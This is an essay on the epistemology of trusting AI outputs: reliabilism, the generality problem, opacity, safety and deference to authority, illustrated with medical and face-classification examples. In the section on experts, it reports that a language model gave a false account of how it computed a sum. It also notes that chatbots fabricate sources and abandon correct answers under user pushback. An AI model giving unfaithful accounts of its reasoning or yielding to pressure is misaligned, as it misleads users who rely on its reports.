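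Suppose a school nurse uses a thermometer whose display is stuck at 37.0 °C on 200 healthy children. Almost every reading will be close to correct, so the thermometer will have an excellent record. But it isn't reliable, because it would miss any fever. A new, properly made thermometer is reliable even though it has no record.

A record is still good evidence of a propensity if it covers varied cases. The nurse would have found the fault by including a few feverish children. Other indicators help with cases the record doesn't cover. For example, an engineer who knows how a thermometer's sensor responds to heat has reason to expect correct readings at temperatures nobody has tried.

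An algorithm can also be reliable in one setting and not in another. Durán suggests that this explains the trouble with Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that advised on cancer treatment. Durán describes it as accurate in the United States but notes reports that IBM exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best judgment. The clinicians could have been wrong, so this disagreement doesn't prove that Watson was. But a Danish hospital couldn't assume that the American results would apply to its own patients.

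*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses a similar change in conditions, in which a face-recognition algorithm may work well until people start wearing surgical masks. Durán recommends suspending the judgment that the algorithm is reliable until the masks come off or developers adapt it, much as we stop relying on our eyes to recognize a distant barn in fog. Durán accepts that reliable systems sometimes fail, but Paul Humphreys argues that a single egregious error can be enough to stop calling a system reliable.

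### A high score for sorting faces

Durán's main example of an impressive score that justifies nothing comes from *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (Wu and Zhang, 2016). Wu and Zhang trained four classifiers on photographs of 1,856 people to tell criminals from noncriminals, and claimed the results established that criminality can be validly inferred from faces. By Durán's count, about 1,120 of the photographs showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted for crimes. The best-known classifier, a neural network, scored 0.954.

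The network gives each face a number, and a higher number means "more likely criminal". The score of 0.954 is the probability that a randomly chosen criminal's photograph gets a higher number than a randomly chosen noncriminal's. A coin toss would score 0.5. Durán takes the score to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, but the share of faces it classifies correctly also depends on where its users put the cutoff between the two labels. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020), a critique of this line of research, quotes an accuracy of 89.51%.

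Even 90% accuracy would mean little outside this collection, in which about two in five people were in the criminal group. Suppose the network correctly labeled 90% of criminals and 90% of everyone else in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them criminals. It would flag 90 of the criminals and 990 of the other 9,900 people, so only one in twelve of the people it flagged would be a criminal.

We also have little reason to expect the network to do this well in the town. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* argues that the high scores in this research come from flawed experiments, in which the labels were correlated with other differences between the photographs. For instance, if the criminals' photographs came from a different source than the rest, a network could learn to recognize the source.

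Durán describes a check that Wu and Zhang ran. They assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the original network hadn't simply memorized the photographs. But it may still have learned only to recognize each photograph's source. Shuffling the labels also breaks any link between label and source, so accuracy would fall in that case too.

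Durán's own objection is that the network had no connection to anything people know about crime. Criminality depends on laws, social and economic conditions, and psychology, none of which entered the algorithm. Durán also notes that developers can raise accuracy by choosing the data and settings, and that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions well while being wrong about how they move. Looking inside the network might show which distances between facial features led to a label, but not that those distances have anything to do with crime.

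A strict reliabilist might ask why the missing theory matters, since people can reliably predict that a medicine will ease pain without knowing how it works, and Durán accepts that clinical trials can vindicate a drug found by data analysis alone. The theory's absence seems to matter mainly as evidence of whether the network is reliable. With no known reason for faces to reveal criminality, and a plausible alternative explanation for the score, we shouldn't expect the network to keep succeeding on new faces. Even if it did, it would be predicting whom the police and courts pursue rather than who commits crimes.

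Durán's work describes the case inconsistently. Durán and Pozzi say that we can call the network reliable because it is accurate, but that we still can't trust it, whereas *Beyond Transparency* calls it unreliable. The second description fits the propensity view better, because one score on one collection of photographs doesn't establish a propensity.

### Which past answers to count

Reliabilism faces a harder problem even when a record is sound, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called the generality problem. When someone looks out of a window and recognizes a maple tree, the process behind the belief is an instance of vision, of vision in daylight and of identifying trees by their leaves. Each type has its own error rate, and reliabilism doesn't specify which type's rate determines whether the belief is justified.

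Suppose doctors have checked 1,000 of a chatbot's past medical answers and found 950 of them right. The woman with the fever asks the chatbot whether she has a kidney infection. Fifty of the checked answers were to questions like hers, and only 30 of those were right. Of the other 950, 920 were right, or about 97%. So the answer she gets comes from a source that is right 95% of the time on medical questions overall and 60% of the time on questions like hers.

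The gap is too large to be bad luck. If the chatbot's accuracy on kidney questions were really 95%, we would expect two or three errors in 50 answers, not 20. The 60% is therefore a much better guide for her. She could narrow the class further. If five of the 50 patients took the same medication as she does, and the chatbot was right about four of them, its accuracy for that group would be 80%. But with only five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 96%, compared with about 46% to 72% for the 50 cases. The narrowest class contains only the present answer. Its "reliability" is 100% if the answer is right and 0% if it is wrong, so it can't help her judge whether the answer is true.

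Juan Comesaña and Michael Bishop have replied, in different forms, that rival theories of justification face the same problem. This may be a good defense of reliabilism against its rivals, but it doesn't help the woman decide which number to use.

Mark Heller proposes that the context of a conversation determines which type of process is relevant. This narrows the options somewhat, since someone asking a chatbot about her health can ignore how well it answers questions about Roman coins. But her purpose alone doesn't determine whether the relevant type is answering medical questions in general or answering kidney questions in particular.

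James Beebe's reply is the most useful here because it draws on statistics. Roughly, among processes that work the same way, the right class is the broadest one within which the success rate doesn't vary with any further relevant factor. The 1,000 medical answers fail this test because their success rate varies greatly by topic. The 50 kidney answers may pass it, but five cases are too few to tell whether medication makes a difference. So Beebe's criterion favors 60% over 95%, and researchers can use it to decide what else to look for. They may still disagree about which factors to test, and the woman can't apply the criterion if the company publishes only the overall figure.

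Durán's "appropriate range of cases" leaves the same question open, since someone has to decide which range is appropriate. Durán quotes Stefan Buijsman, who argues that reliabilists need a method for determining the range over which to measure reliability, but sets such questions of method aside.

Schmidt and Blatt would give much of this work to certifiers, independent institutions that test systems against recognized standards. Developers would have to tell certifiers about the system's main components and design choices, the problems they foresee, and what they have done about those problems. A certifier could then test the chatbot on kidney questions and publish the result, and the woman could rely on that result without choosing the class herself. She would be taking the certifier's word for it, so she would have to judge whether the certifier is reliable.

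She also has to decide whether 60% is good enough. It is more than half, which Schmidt and Blatt treat as the minimum for reliability, but they argue that the threshold should rise with the stakes. 60% may be fine if she only wants to know what to read about while she waits for the doctor, but it is much too low if a wrong answer would lead her to skip the appointment.

### What reliability adds to trustworthiness

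Like most philosophers, Durán and Pozzi take trust to be reliance plus an "extra factor". They survey several accounts on which people can trust AI and find that all of them assume some form of reliability. They therefore urge researchers to establish reliability before asking whether people can trust AI in a moral sense. They argue that computational reliabilism suits this task because it draws evidence from many independent sources and keeps people involved in judging the system.

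Reliability can give the woman good reason to believe an answer, but it doesn't make the chatbot responsible for the answer or make it care about her. Durán and Pozzi leave open whether something else could.

In some decisions, a well-founded belief isn't enough either. Durán and Pozzi imagine a judge who sends a defendant to prison because of the curve of their nose. They argue this would violate the defendant's rights and due process, however accurate the network's predictions were. A lower error rate would make the judge's belief better founded, but the defendant would still have a right to a decision based on evidence of what they did.

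## Objections: opaque models, fragile outputs and learned instruments

Reliabilists think the woman with the fever may treat a chatbot's advice much as she treats her thermometer's reading, provided someone has good evidence that the chatbot is reliable. Tests can provide such evidence for a thermometer, but critics doubt that they can for a neural network. A neural network computes its output from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it.

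### Two models with the same score

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on such networks and asks what kind of justification they have. Duede argues that it neither comes from a record of past accuracy nor resembles the justification people have for relying on instruments or experts.

Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has no useful track record as a whole, because nobody knows how many attempts to train a good model have failed. A single model can have one, since its developers hold back some data during training and then measure how often the model is right about those unseen cases. Duede gives two reasons why even a high score on this test isn't enough.

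One objection is that very different models can get the same score. Durán mentions a well-known classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background instead of by the animals. Suppose a second classifier relies on fur and muzzles. If every wolf in the test photographs stands in snow and no husky does, both classifiers will score 100%. They will disagree about a husky photographed in snow, and we can't tell from the scores which one to believe.

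The other reason is that cases that are each rare can be common in total. Suppose 10,000 rare conditions could cause a medical model to make mistakes, and each affects one patient in 100,000. Together they affect about 10% of patients. A test on 1,000 patients would include about 100 such people and leave roughly 9,900 of the conditions untested. The test would give a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on patients like those tested. But it would reveal little about which conditions the model gets wrong, and a clinic with a different mix of patients could see very different results.

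Scientists can often settle such doubts by examining how a model works, and anyone who saw that a classifier was using snow would reject it. Neural networks are hard to examine this way because they are opaque. Their developers can read every weight but can't interpret the weights as a theory of wolves or of kidney disease. Durán's reliabilism can accommodate part of this argument, since it already requires more evidence than a score. But Duede also argues that this evidence can't be the kind used for ordinary instruments.

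### Geiger counters and simulations

Duede calls instruments that work by a physical process "physically mediated." In a Geiger counter, for example, radiation knocks an electron loose from an atom of gas. A strong electric field speeds the electron up until it knocks more electrons loose, and the resulting avalanche produces a pulse of current. If the voltage is high enough, this happens whether or not the user understands the physics. People can rely on such instruments without understanding them if careful tests have established when they work. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time could explain how lenses magnify, and alchemists tested for acids with litmus long before chemists had the concept of pH.

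A neural network also runs on a physical machine, but its reliability doesn't come from the physics of the chip. The network is a mathematical function, and someone with enough patience could work out its output with pen and paper.

In that respect it is more like a computer simulation, which Duede calls theoretically mediated. No formula gives the future position of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), so a computer estimates it by applying the equations of motion over many tiny time steps. Paul Humphreys saw a new philosophical problem here, because nobody can check all the steps. Duede is less worried, because scientists have good reason to accept the equations and know why small steps give a good approximation and when they don't. With a neural network, scientists know the arithmetic, in which each layer passes weighted sums to the next, but not what principles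 it implements, so they can't work out where those principles stop applying.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, hope to find such principles. In 2022 Duede saw no good reason to believe that networks contain any that people could understand. The methods of the time mostly showed how changing a particular input would change the output, for instance by marking the pixels that mattered most to a classification.

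Later work has weakened this premise. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. People can understand this procedure, but the tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

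So networks do contain some readable structure, but Duede's argument can still hold, because it depends only on the weaker premise that nobody can yet read a whole model well enough to predict where it will fail. A researcher might know that one neuron responds to fever and another to back pain without knowing how the model weighs the two in a pregnant patient.

### Experts and their reasons

Duede then compares neural networks with experts. Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof but knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that other mathematicians have reviewed the work. Duede calls these facts higher-order reasons, meaning reasons to think that good first-order reasons exist, in this case a sound proof. They are enough for the physicist only because somebody has examined the proof. Duede argues that even if a neural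 network has reasons for its output, nobody can examine them because the network is opaque.

Duede's paper, published in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, is about networks that output a prediction or a label. A chatbot also writes out reasons, which people can judge on their merits, but these may not be what produced the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, which was not the method it had used. The false account is harmless here because carrying the one is a sound method that anyone can use to check the sum. It would matter more if a chatbot suggested a kidney infection because the woman mentioned her back first, and then cited her fever and back pain. Her doctor could judge whether those symptoms support the diagnosis, but not whether the chatbot would have given the same answer if she had listed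 them in another order.

Some philosophers defend comparing AI to experts by pointing out that patients can't follow their doctors' reasoning either. According to PhilPeople, Boisseau's *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026) disputes that this shared opacity justifies the same "blind trust" in both. Duede's argument suggests one difference, which is that other doctors can ask about a doctor's reasoning and point out a mistake, whereas a network may be opaque to everyone.

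Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to Boisseau in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that the comparison is meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert. This is plausible for chatbots, since researchers can score a chatbot's diagnoses as they would a thermometer's readings, and a doctor can assess its arguments as they would a colleague's. But a source that partly resembles each may still fall short of both, for example if its record is mediocre and its stated reasons are not what produced its answers.

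In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine attribute the expertise to a hybrid of the AI system and a person who has successfully made it part of their own thinking. This would help the woman only if her doctor used the chatbot that way. Such a hybrid also resembles the "extended" agents that Koskinen doubts can take responsibility for an opaque system.

### Testing a network by experiment

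Duede concludes that relying on neural networks requires a new kind of justification. Scientists usually observe and experiment to learn about the world. Interpretability researchers now observe and experiment on a network to find out whether it is a good way to learn about the world. Duede finds this promising but describes it as a beginning.

This isn't obviously new, because Duede accepts that careful tests could justify relying on a telescope before anyone understood optics. Duede answers that networks are mathematical functions rather than physical devices. But a network with fixed weights is at least as constant as mercury, and it always gives the same output for the same input unless its developers add randomness.

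A better reason for treating networks differently is that test results are weaker evidence about the untested cases in between. If the mercury in a thermometer rises steadily at 36, 37, 39 and 40 °C, we can safely assume that it won't fall at 38 °C. We can't safely assume the same regularity in networks, since a small printed patch can make image classifiers label other objects as toasters. But this seems to be a difference of degree, and researchers can reduce it by testing more varied cases.

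Opacity then matters less where good tests are available. *Of Opaque Oracles*, a reply to Koskinen, discusses AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It argues that scientists can depend on an opaque system if researchers have shown by experiment that it is reliable for the purpose at hand. The scientists still have to trust those researchers to have tested it properly, but nobody has to understand the system fully. Proteins suit this approach well because laboratories can measure their shapes independently. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, similarly argues that a sound inductive basis can be enough to trust AI that nobody can explain.

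### Reliable but unsafe

Pritchard argues that even a source with an excellent record may not deserve trust. A parachute might open 99% of the time but have a design flaw that makes it nearly fail at every jump. Pritchard would call it reliable but not *safe*, where an outcome is safe if it couldn't easily have failed to occur. Pritchard thinks this is why skydivers carry a reserve parachute. The main one rarely fails, but with a reserve, both couldn't easily fail on the same jump.

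Pritchard holds that knowledge also requires safety. People who conclude from the long odds that their lottery ticket has lost are almost certainly right, but they don't know it, because their belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. People who read the result in a respected newspaper do know, because the newspaper takes great care to print it correctly.

On this view, generative AI is like the flawed parachute. Chatbots usually give accurate answers but sometimes invent facts, and even sources to support them. When a user points out the error, the chatbot usually admits it at once, which suggests to Pritchard that it was neither confused nor lying. Pritchard instead attributes the error to what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". Training makes true answers the default, but the model has no concern for truth, so it can easily produce a false one. Pritchard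 also points out that changing an image too slightly for people to notice can make an AI system describe it wrongly.

Some of this evidence is weak. Chatbots abandon correct answers as well as wrong ones when users object, so a quick retraction is little evidence of how the original answer arose. The work Pritchard cites on images dates from 2019, before today's chatbots. Researchers tend to find the image changes that cause errors by searching for them, so the existence of such changes doesn't show that an ordinary photograph could easily have caused the error.

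Fragility also varies from question to question. A chatbot may name the capital of France correctly however the user phrases the question, but invent a different reference each time someone asks for an obscure article. The answer about France couldn't easily have been wrong. Pritchard would still call it unsafe, because the user's only basis for believing it is that it came from generative AI. This raises the generality problem again, because the user could describe the basis more narrowly, as an answer from generative AI to a simple question about geography, and the answer then looks safe.

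Many ordinary instruments would fail Pritchard's standard too. A thermometer's tip can easily slip out from under the tongue, making it read low. Suppose a laboratory's urine test is wrong for one sample in 100 because bacteria from the skin sometimes get into the cup. This could easily have happened to any sample, so by Pritchard's standard a doctor with a single positive result doesn't know that the patient has an infection. Starting treatment may still be reasonable, and the doctor can order a second test if more depends on the answer.

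Safety may therefore be a good condition for knowledge but too strict a condition for reliance, although Pritchard requires it for both. It is also difficult to apply. Suppose a newspaper misprints one lottery result in 100,000, and a ticket has a one in 50 million chance of winning. Then a reader's belief about the winning numbers is 500 times as likely to be false as the belief that a given ticket lost, yet Pritchard counts only the reader's belief as knowledge. Safety depends on how different the world would have to be for the belief to be false, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

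### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys's objection to reliabilism concerns how bad a source's errors are, not how easily they happen. He describes "statistically insignificant but serious errors", which are too rare to change a system's success rate but bad enough that people should stop calling the system reliable. Durán illustrates them with the Ariane 5 rocket. About 37 seconds after launch in 1996, its guidance software failed to convert a number related to its horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold values above 32,767, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight.

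Serious errors matter for two reasons, and the first is their cost. An adviser that is wrong five times in 100, losing its users $10 each time, costs them an average of 50 cents per answer. An adviser that is wrong once in 1,000, losing them $10,000 each time, costs them an average of $10 per answer. The second adviser is much more accurate but 20 times as expensive to rely on. A reliabilist can easily accept this, because the cost of an error affects whether to act on an answer, not how likely the answer is to be true.

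Second, an error can be evidence about the source. If a doctor says the kidneys are in the chest, that one mistake gives patients reason to doubt everything else the doctor says about kidneys. This is closer to Humphreys's point that serious errors can undermine the belief that a source knows its subject.

Durán replies that such errors have causes, which people can trace to the evidence for the system's reliability. That evidence may have been inadequate, like a face-recognition test that included no masked faces, or incorrect, like the high accuracy of the network that sorted faces into criminals and noncriminals. It may also have been missing, as when nobody had checked whether the NarxCare system could tell a patient's medicines from her pets'. The system flagged the patient, Kathryn, as a likely drug abuser because the pharmacy records under her name included her pets' prescriptions.

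Durán adds that some errors are bad luck, such as a random hardware fault in a reliable system, and proposes identifying them by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic and needs a diagnosis. If it doesn't, and there is good reason to think it was random, people can keep treating the system as reliable.

This test works poorly for chatbots, which usually generate their words partly at random. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to one patient in 1,000, with a different drug each time. Each error would be unlikely to recur on a second run, so it would look like bad luck. But the chatbot's tendency to make such errors would be stable. To detect it, researchers would have to look for dangerous recommendations of any kind across thousands of runs.

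### Instruments that learn what to measure

All of these arguments assume that we know what the instrument is supposed to measure. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that machine learning makes this uncertain too. The makers of a traditional instrument decide in advance how its readings relate to the world, usually from physics, and then calibrate it against a known standard. An AI system learns that relation from data, so the choice of training examples, their labels and the error to be minimized all become part of the measuring procedure.

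Suppose two companies train networks to score kidney damage from scans. One company's radiologists label borderline training scans as damaged, and the other's don't. The two networks will give the same patient different scores even though neither is malfunctioning, because they have learned to measure slightly different things. Melting ice could show which of two thermometers is off, but there may be no comparable standard for the severity of kidney damage.

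Žliobaitė thinks this weakens the usual safeguards without making them useless. Calibration and validation may show only how a system performs on data like the test data. Two laboratories may get different results from what seems to be the same system because one has a version that was trained on different data or recently updated. Peer reviewers often can't see the choices built into a system or lack the expertise to judge them. A confidence score can also hide the reason for doubt. A blurry scan and an unfamiliar kind of patient might both reduce it to 70%, but the first calls for a better scan and the second may call for a different method.

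Žliobaitė's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often such problems occur. Traditional instruments depend on a few human choices, such as where in the body to take a temperature, which users can learn from the leaflet, whereas doctors who use an image-analysis system often can't find out how its developers selected and labeled thousands of scans. Part of the reasoning now happens inside the instrument, but Žliobaitė doesn't conclude that the system is an agent. The people who build and use it remain responsible for deciding whether to believe its output.

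### Answers that can be checked

Most of these objections no longer apply when someone can check the answer itself. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, ties opacity to a responsible person's inability to survey the steps of a process in time. That person doesn't need to survey the steps if they can confirm the output another way. Duede agrees that opacity doesn't matter to justification in such cases.

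Mathematics has the clearest examples. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. An AI model might answer no, construct a counterexample and write a formal proof that it works, which a proof checker then accepts. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof written in a precise formal language only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules.

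People could believe this result without trusting the model or knowing how often its proofs are right. Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's attempted proofs is correct, and a checker accepts every correct proof and one in a million incorrect ones. Then about 99.9% of the proofs that pass will be correct. This works only if the checker is extremely good. If it accepted one incorrect proof in 100, only about 9% of the proofs that passed would be correct, and the model's record would matter a great deal.

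Mathematicians have good reason to think checkers are this good. A checker is a theoretically mediated instrument in Duede's sense, since people know the rules of logic it applies and why those rules are sound. A checked proof also meets Pritchard's standard, because if the model had made a mistake, the checker would almost certainly have rejected the proof.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question. Suppose someone formalizing the invariant subspace problem forgot to require that the space be complex and infinite-dimensional. A quarter turn of an ordinary plane would then count as a counterexample, because it moves every line through the center to a different line. The checker would correctly accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't answer the original question.

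The same approach works wherever checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 may take a while, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. Software is harder to check. Running a program on sample inputs tests only those inputs, while formal verification proves that the program meets a specification for every possible input. Durán notes that formal verification would have caught the error in the Ariane 5 software. But the specification would have had to include the new rocket's higher speeds, and the engineers' original mistake was leaving out what had changed.

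Outside mathematics and software, a check usually confirms only part of an answer. A user can look up whether an article a chatbot cites exists, but has to read it to find out whether it supports the chatbot's claim. Checking can also take as long as doing the work without AI. Some answers can't be checked in time to be useful, or at all. If a chatbot says one antibiotic would work better for a patient than another, she can take the recommended one and see whether she recovers, but she can't find out how the other would have worked.

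Her original question is easier, because a laboratory can test her urine for infection. If she believes the diagnosis because of that test, the chatbot has only given her a reason to get tested, and she doesn't need to trust the chatbot or know its record. But the result may take a day or two, and until then she has to decide how seriously to take the chatbot's answer.

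## How much weight an AI's answer should carry

Until her laboratory result arrives, the woman with the fever has to combine the chatbot's answer with what she already believed about her kidneys. Probability theory has a rule for doing this, which works for a thermometer, a doctor or a chatbot as long as someone knows how accurate the source is.

### Advice as evidence

An answer is evidence if the source is more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which measures the strength of the evidence. By Bayes' theorem:

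odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is as likely to have a kidney infection as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. An AI system reports an infection for 90% of patients who have one and 10% of those who don't, a likelihood ratio of 9. If it reports an infection for this patient, the odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

The doctor also examines the patient before seeing the AI's answer and gets 75% of such cases right, which gives the doctor's conclusion a likelihood ratio of 3. If their errors are independent, so that the doctor is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong, we can multiply the ratios. When both conclude that there is an infection, the odds are 27 to 1, and their shared answer has a 96.4% chance of being right. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 3 in the AI's favor, and its answer has a 75% chance of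 being right.

So the doctor should side with the AI in every disagreement, but the examination still matters because it changes how likely the AI's answer is to be right. Suppose a hospital starts treatment when an infection is at least 90% likely and otherwise orders another test. If the AI reports an infection, the patient gets treatment when the doctor agrees and another test when the doctor doesn't.

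The examination can also change the verdict if the doctor is more accurate with some patients than with others. If the doctor is right about 95% of patients with a particular sign, the doctor's conclusion about them has a likelihood ratio of 19. That is higher than the AI's 9, so when the two disagree about such a patient, the doctor has a 68% chance of being right.

The chatbot that answered 60% of kidney questions correctly has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so its answer should barely change anyone's mind. If we instead use its 95% accuracy on medical questions overall, the ratio is 19. The weight its answer should carry therefore depends heavily on which past answers we count, which is the generality problem.

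### Shared errors

Doctors and AI systems may not err independently. A misleading symptom can fool both, especially if the AI learned from doctors' records. The AI's answer may also sway a doctor who sees it before examining the patient. The table keeps the AI's accuracy at 90% and the doctor's at 75%, and changes only how often both are wrong at once.

| When the AI is wrong, the doctor is also wrong | Shared answer is right | AI is right when they disagree | At least one is right |
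|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time (independent errors) | 96.4% | 75% | 97.5% |
| 50% of the time | 93.3% | 80% | 95% |
| 100% of the time | 88.2% | 100% | 90% |

As the AI's and the doctor's errors overlap more, their agreement becomes weaker evidence that the answer is right. In the last row, the AI is right 90% of the time overall but slightly less often when the doctor agrees, because all its errors fall among those cases. The last column shows the highest accuracy anyone could reach by choosing between the two answers. If the doctor makes every mistake the AI makes, choosing between them can't improve on the AI's accuracy.

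The same reasoning applies to asking two chatbots. If their developers trained them on much the same text, a second "yes" may add little to the first.

### Base rates

Even odds were a convenient starting point, but most conditions are much less common. Suppose an AI system flags 90% of people who have an infection (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18.

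Suppose 10% of the patients at a clinic have an infection. Of every 1,000 patients, an AI system flags 90 of the 100 who are infected and 45 of the 900 who aren't, so a positive result is right 67% of the time. Then suppose people at home use the same system whenever they feel unwell, and only 1% of them are infected. Of every 10,000 users, it flags 90 of the 100 who are infected and 495 of the 9,900 who aren't, so a positive result is right only 15% of the time.

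Overall accuracy can hide this. A system that always answered "no infection" would be correct for 99% of the people at home, compared with 95% for the system just described, but its answer would have a likelihood ratio of 1, like a reading from the school nurse's stuck thermometer.

Users also need to know whether an answer already includes the base rate. If a system reports a 67% chance of infection, and its stated confidence is accurate for the clinic's patients, 10% of whom are infected, then the 67% already includes that base rate. A doctor at the clinic shouldn't adjust for it again, but someone at home should adjust for the different base rate there. Some tools avoid the confusion by reporting a likelihood ratio instead. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, describe one that compares a recorded robbery call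 with a suspect's interview. Its ratio indicates how strongly the recordings suggest a single speaker. Investigators separately consider how likely the suspect was to be the caller before the comparison.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Some philosophers think that people who consult an authority shouldn't combine its judgment with their own. In 2012 Linda Zagzebski adapted this view, called preemption, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. On her view, the fact that an authority believes something "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing" it.

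In *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, Popowicz gives the example of an authority who is 78% confident of a claim that your own reasons count against. If you give those reasons any weight, you will end up less than 78% confident. But Popowicz assumes the authority is more likely than you to have the right level of confidence, so you have probably made your belief worse.

How much your own reasons against a claim should lower your confidence in it depends on whether the authority has already considered them. Suppose they have a likelihood ratio of 3 against the claim. If the authority doesn't know about them, they should lower your confidence from 78% to 54%. If the authority has already weighed them properly, lowering your confidence would count them twice. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, base a limited defense of preemption on this second possibility, arguing that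 an authority's belief typically gives a layperson reason to think the belief results from a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence.

The woman told the chatbot about her fever, so she shouldn't treat the fever as further support for its answer. But if she forgot to mention that she had a kidney infection last year, that is separate evidence she still has to weigh herself. Popowicz similarly contrasts asking the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles, where a layperson's observations are irrelevant, with asking a doctor about one's own illness, where the patient knows things the doctor may not.

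Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that preemption also gives problematic results when a person and an authority already share a belief. In the doctor's case, a strict preemptionist would be 90% confident whatever the examination showed, although the right figures are 96.4% for agreement and 75% for disagreement. Jäger also objects that preemption "unhinges" beliefs from the reasons that support them. Zagzebski replies that when people can't have both, having more true beliefs is better than having beliefs that reflect all their reasons.

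### Whether AI can be an authority

Rico Hauswald extended the discussion to "artificial epistemic authorities" in 2025. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Hauswald argues that AI can be an authority in a functional sense, because users defer to it much as laypeople defer to human authorities, with a similar gap in knowledge. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines* *or LLMs* (2025), Mizrahi objects that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) can't be authorities because no one can hold them accountable. Bell thinks revising concepts like authority to fit AI does little to answer the important questions.

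In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario and colleagues attribute expertise only to a human and an AI together, because they think an AI system alone lacks the necessary understanding and intellectual abilities. They conclude that any duty to defer is owed to this pair and not to the AI.

These disputes affect whom to trust or blame, but not how to calculate the weight an answer should carry. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time on questions like the woman's, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 9 whether or not it understands kidneys. Ferrario and colleagues' proposal does change which accuracy matters. If her doctor uses an AI system, she needs to know how often the pair is right, which may be more or less often than the AI alone.

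### Adding the AI's answer to one's own reasons

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems can be authorities but rejects preemption, the view that people should set their own reasons aside when they defer to an authority. Lange thinks AI strengthens three familiar objections to this view. First, authorities can miss things, and users who know that an AI system is usually right may wrongly assume that it has already considered their own reasons. Second, preemption can trap people in a community with bad authorities, which is harder to notice when algorithms choose what people see. Third, an opaque system may give people no reasons in return for the ones they set aside.

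The first two objections are partly about how people misuse authority. A preemptionist can agree that users shouldn't defer to a system outside the area where it is reliable. Lange also writes that AI systems lack signs of failure, such as hesitation or self-doubt. This describes an image classifier better than a chatbot, which often expresses doubt, though this doubt may not match its errors.

On Lange's alternative, the total evidence view, an AI's output is one reason to add to the user's others. In practice, Lange recommends deferring to a recognized authority unless one of four conditions holds:

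1. The question lies outside the area for which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This is closer to preemption than its name suggests. When none of the conditions holds, the user simply defers. Constantin and Grundmann could also accept the fourth condition, since they assume that the authority has evaluated the layperson's evidence. Lange doesn't say how much weight the user's reasons should get once a condition is met. The likelihood ratio gives that weight, at least for reasons whose strength someone can estimate.

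The third condition also applies to second opinions. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses a proposal to consult another doctor whenever a doctor and an AI disagree. Suppose the second doctor is also right 75% of the time and sides with the first. If all three make their errors independently, the doctors' combined likelihood ratio is 9, the same as the AI's, so the odds are even. But if the two doctors learned the same faulty rule of thumb, the AI is still more likely to be right.

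But Pozzi and colleagues doubt that every disagreement has this form. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr. Parker recommends monitoring the patient without treatment. The patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is afraid of bleeding. The AI may have lacked this information, but the disagreement is also partly about what risks the patient is willing to take, which no record of accuracy can settle.

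### Why adding reasons can backfire

The preemptionist's best reply is that people are often bad at weighing their own reasons. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each estimate the size of a kidney stone. The doctor's typical error is 2 mm and the AI's is 1 mm, and the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. The best combination gives the AI's estimate 80% of the weight and reduces the typical error to about 0.9 mm. But if the doctor weights the two estimates equally, the typical error is about 1.1 mm, which is worse than using the AI's estimate alone.

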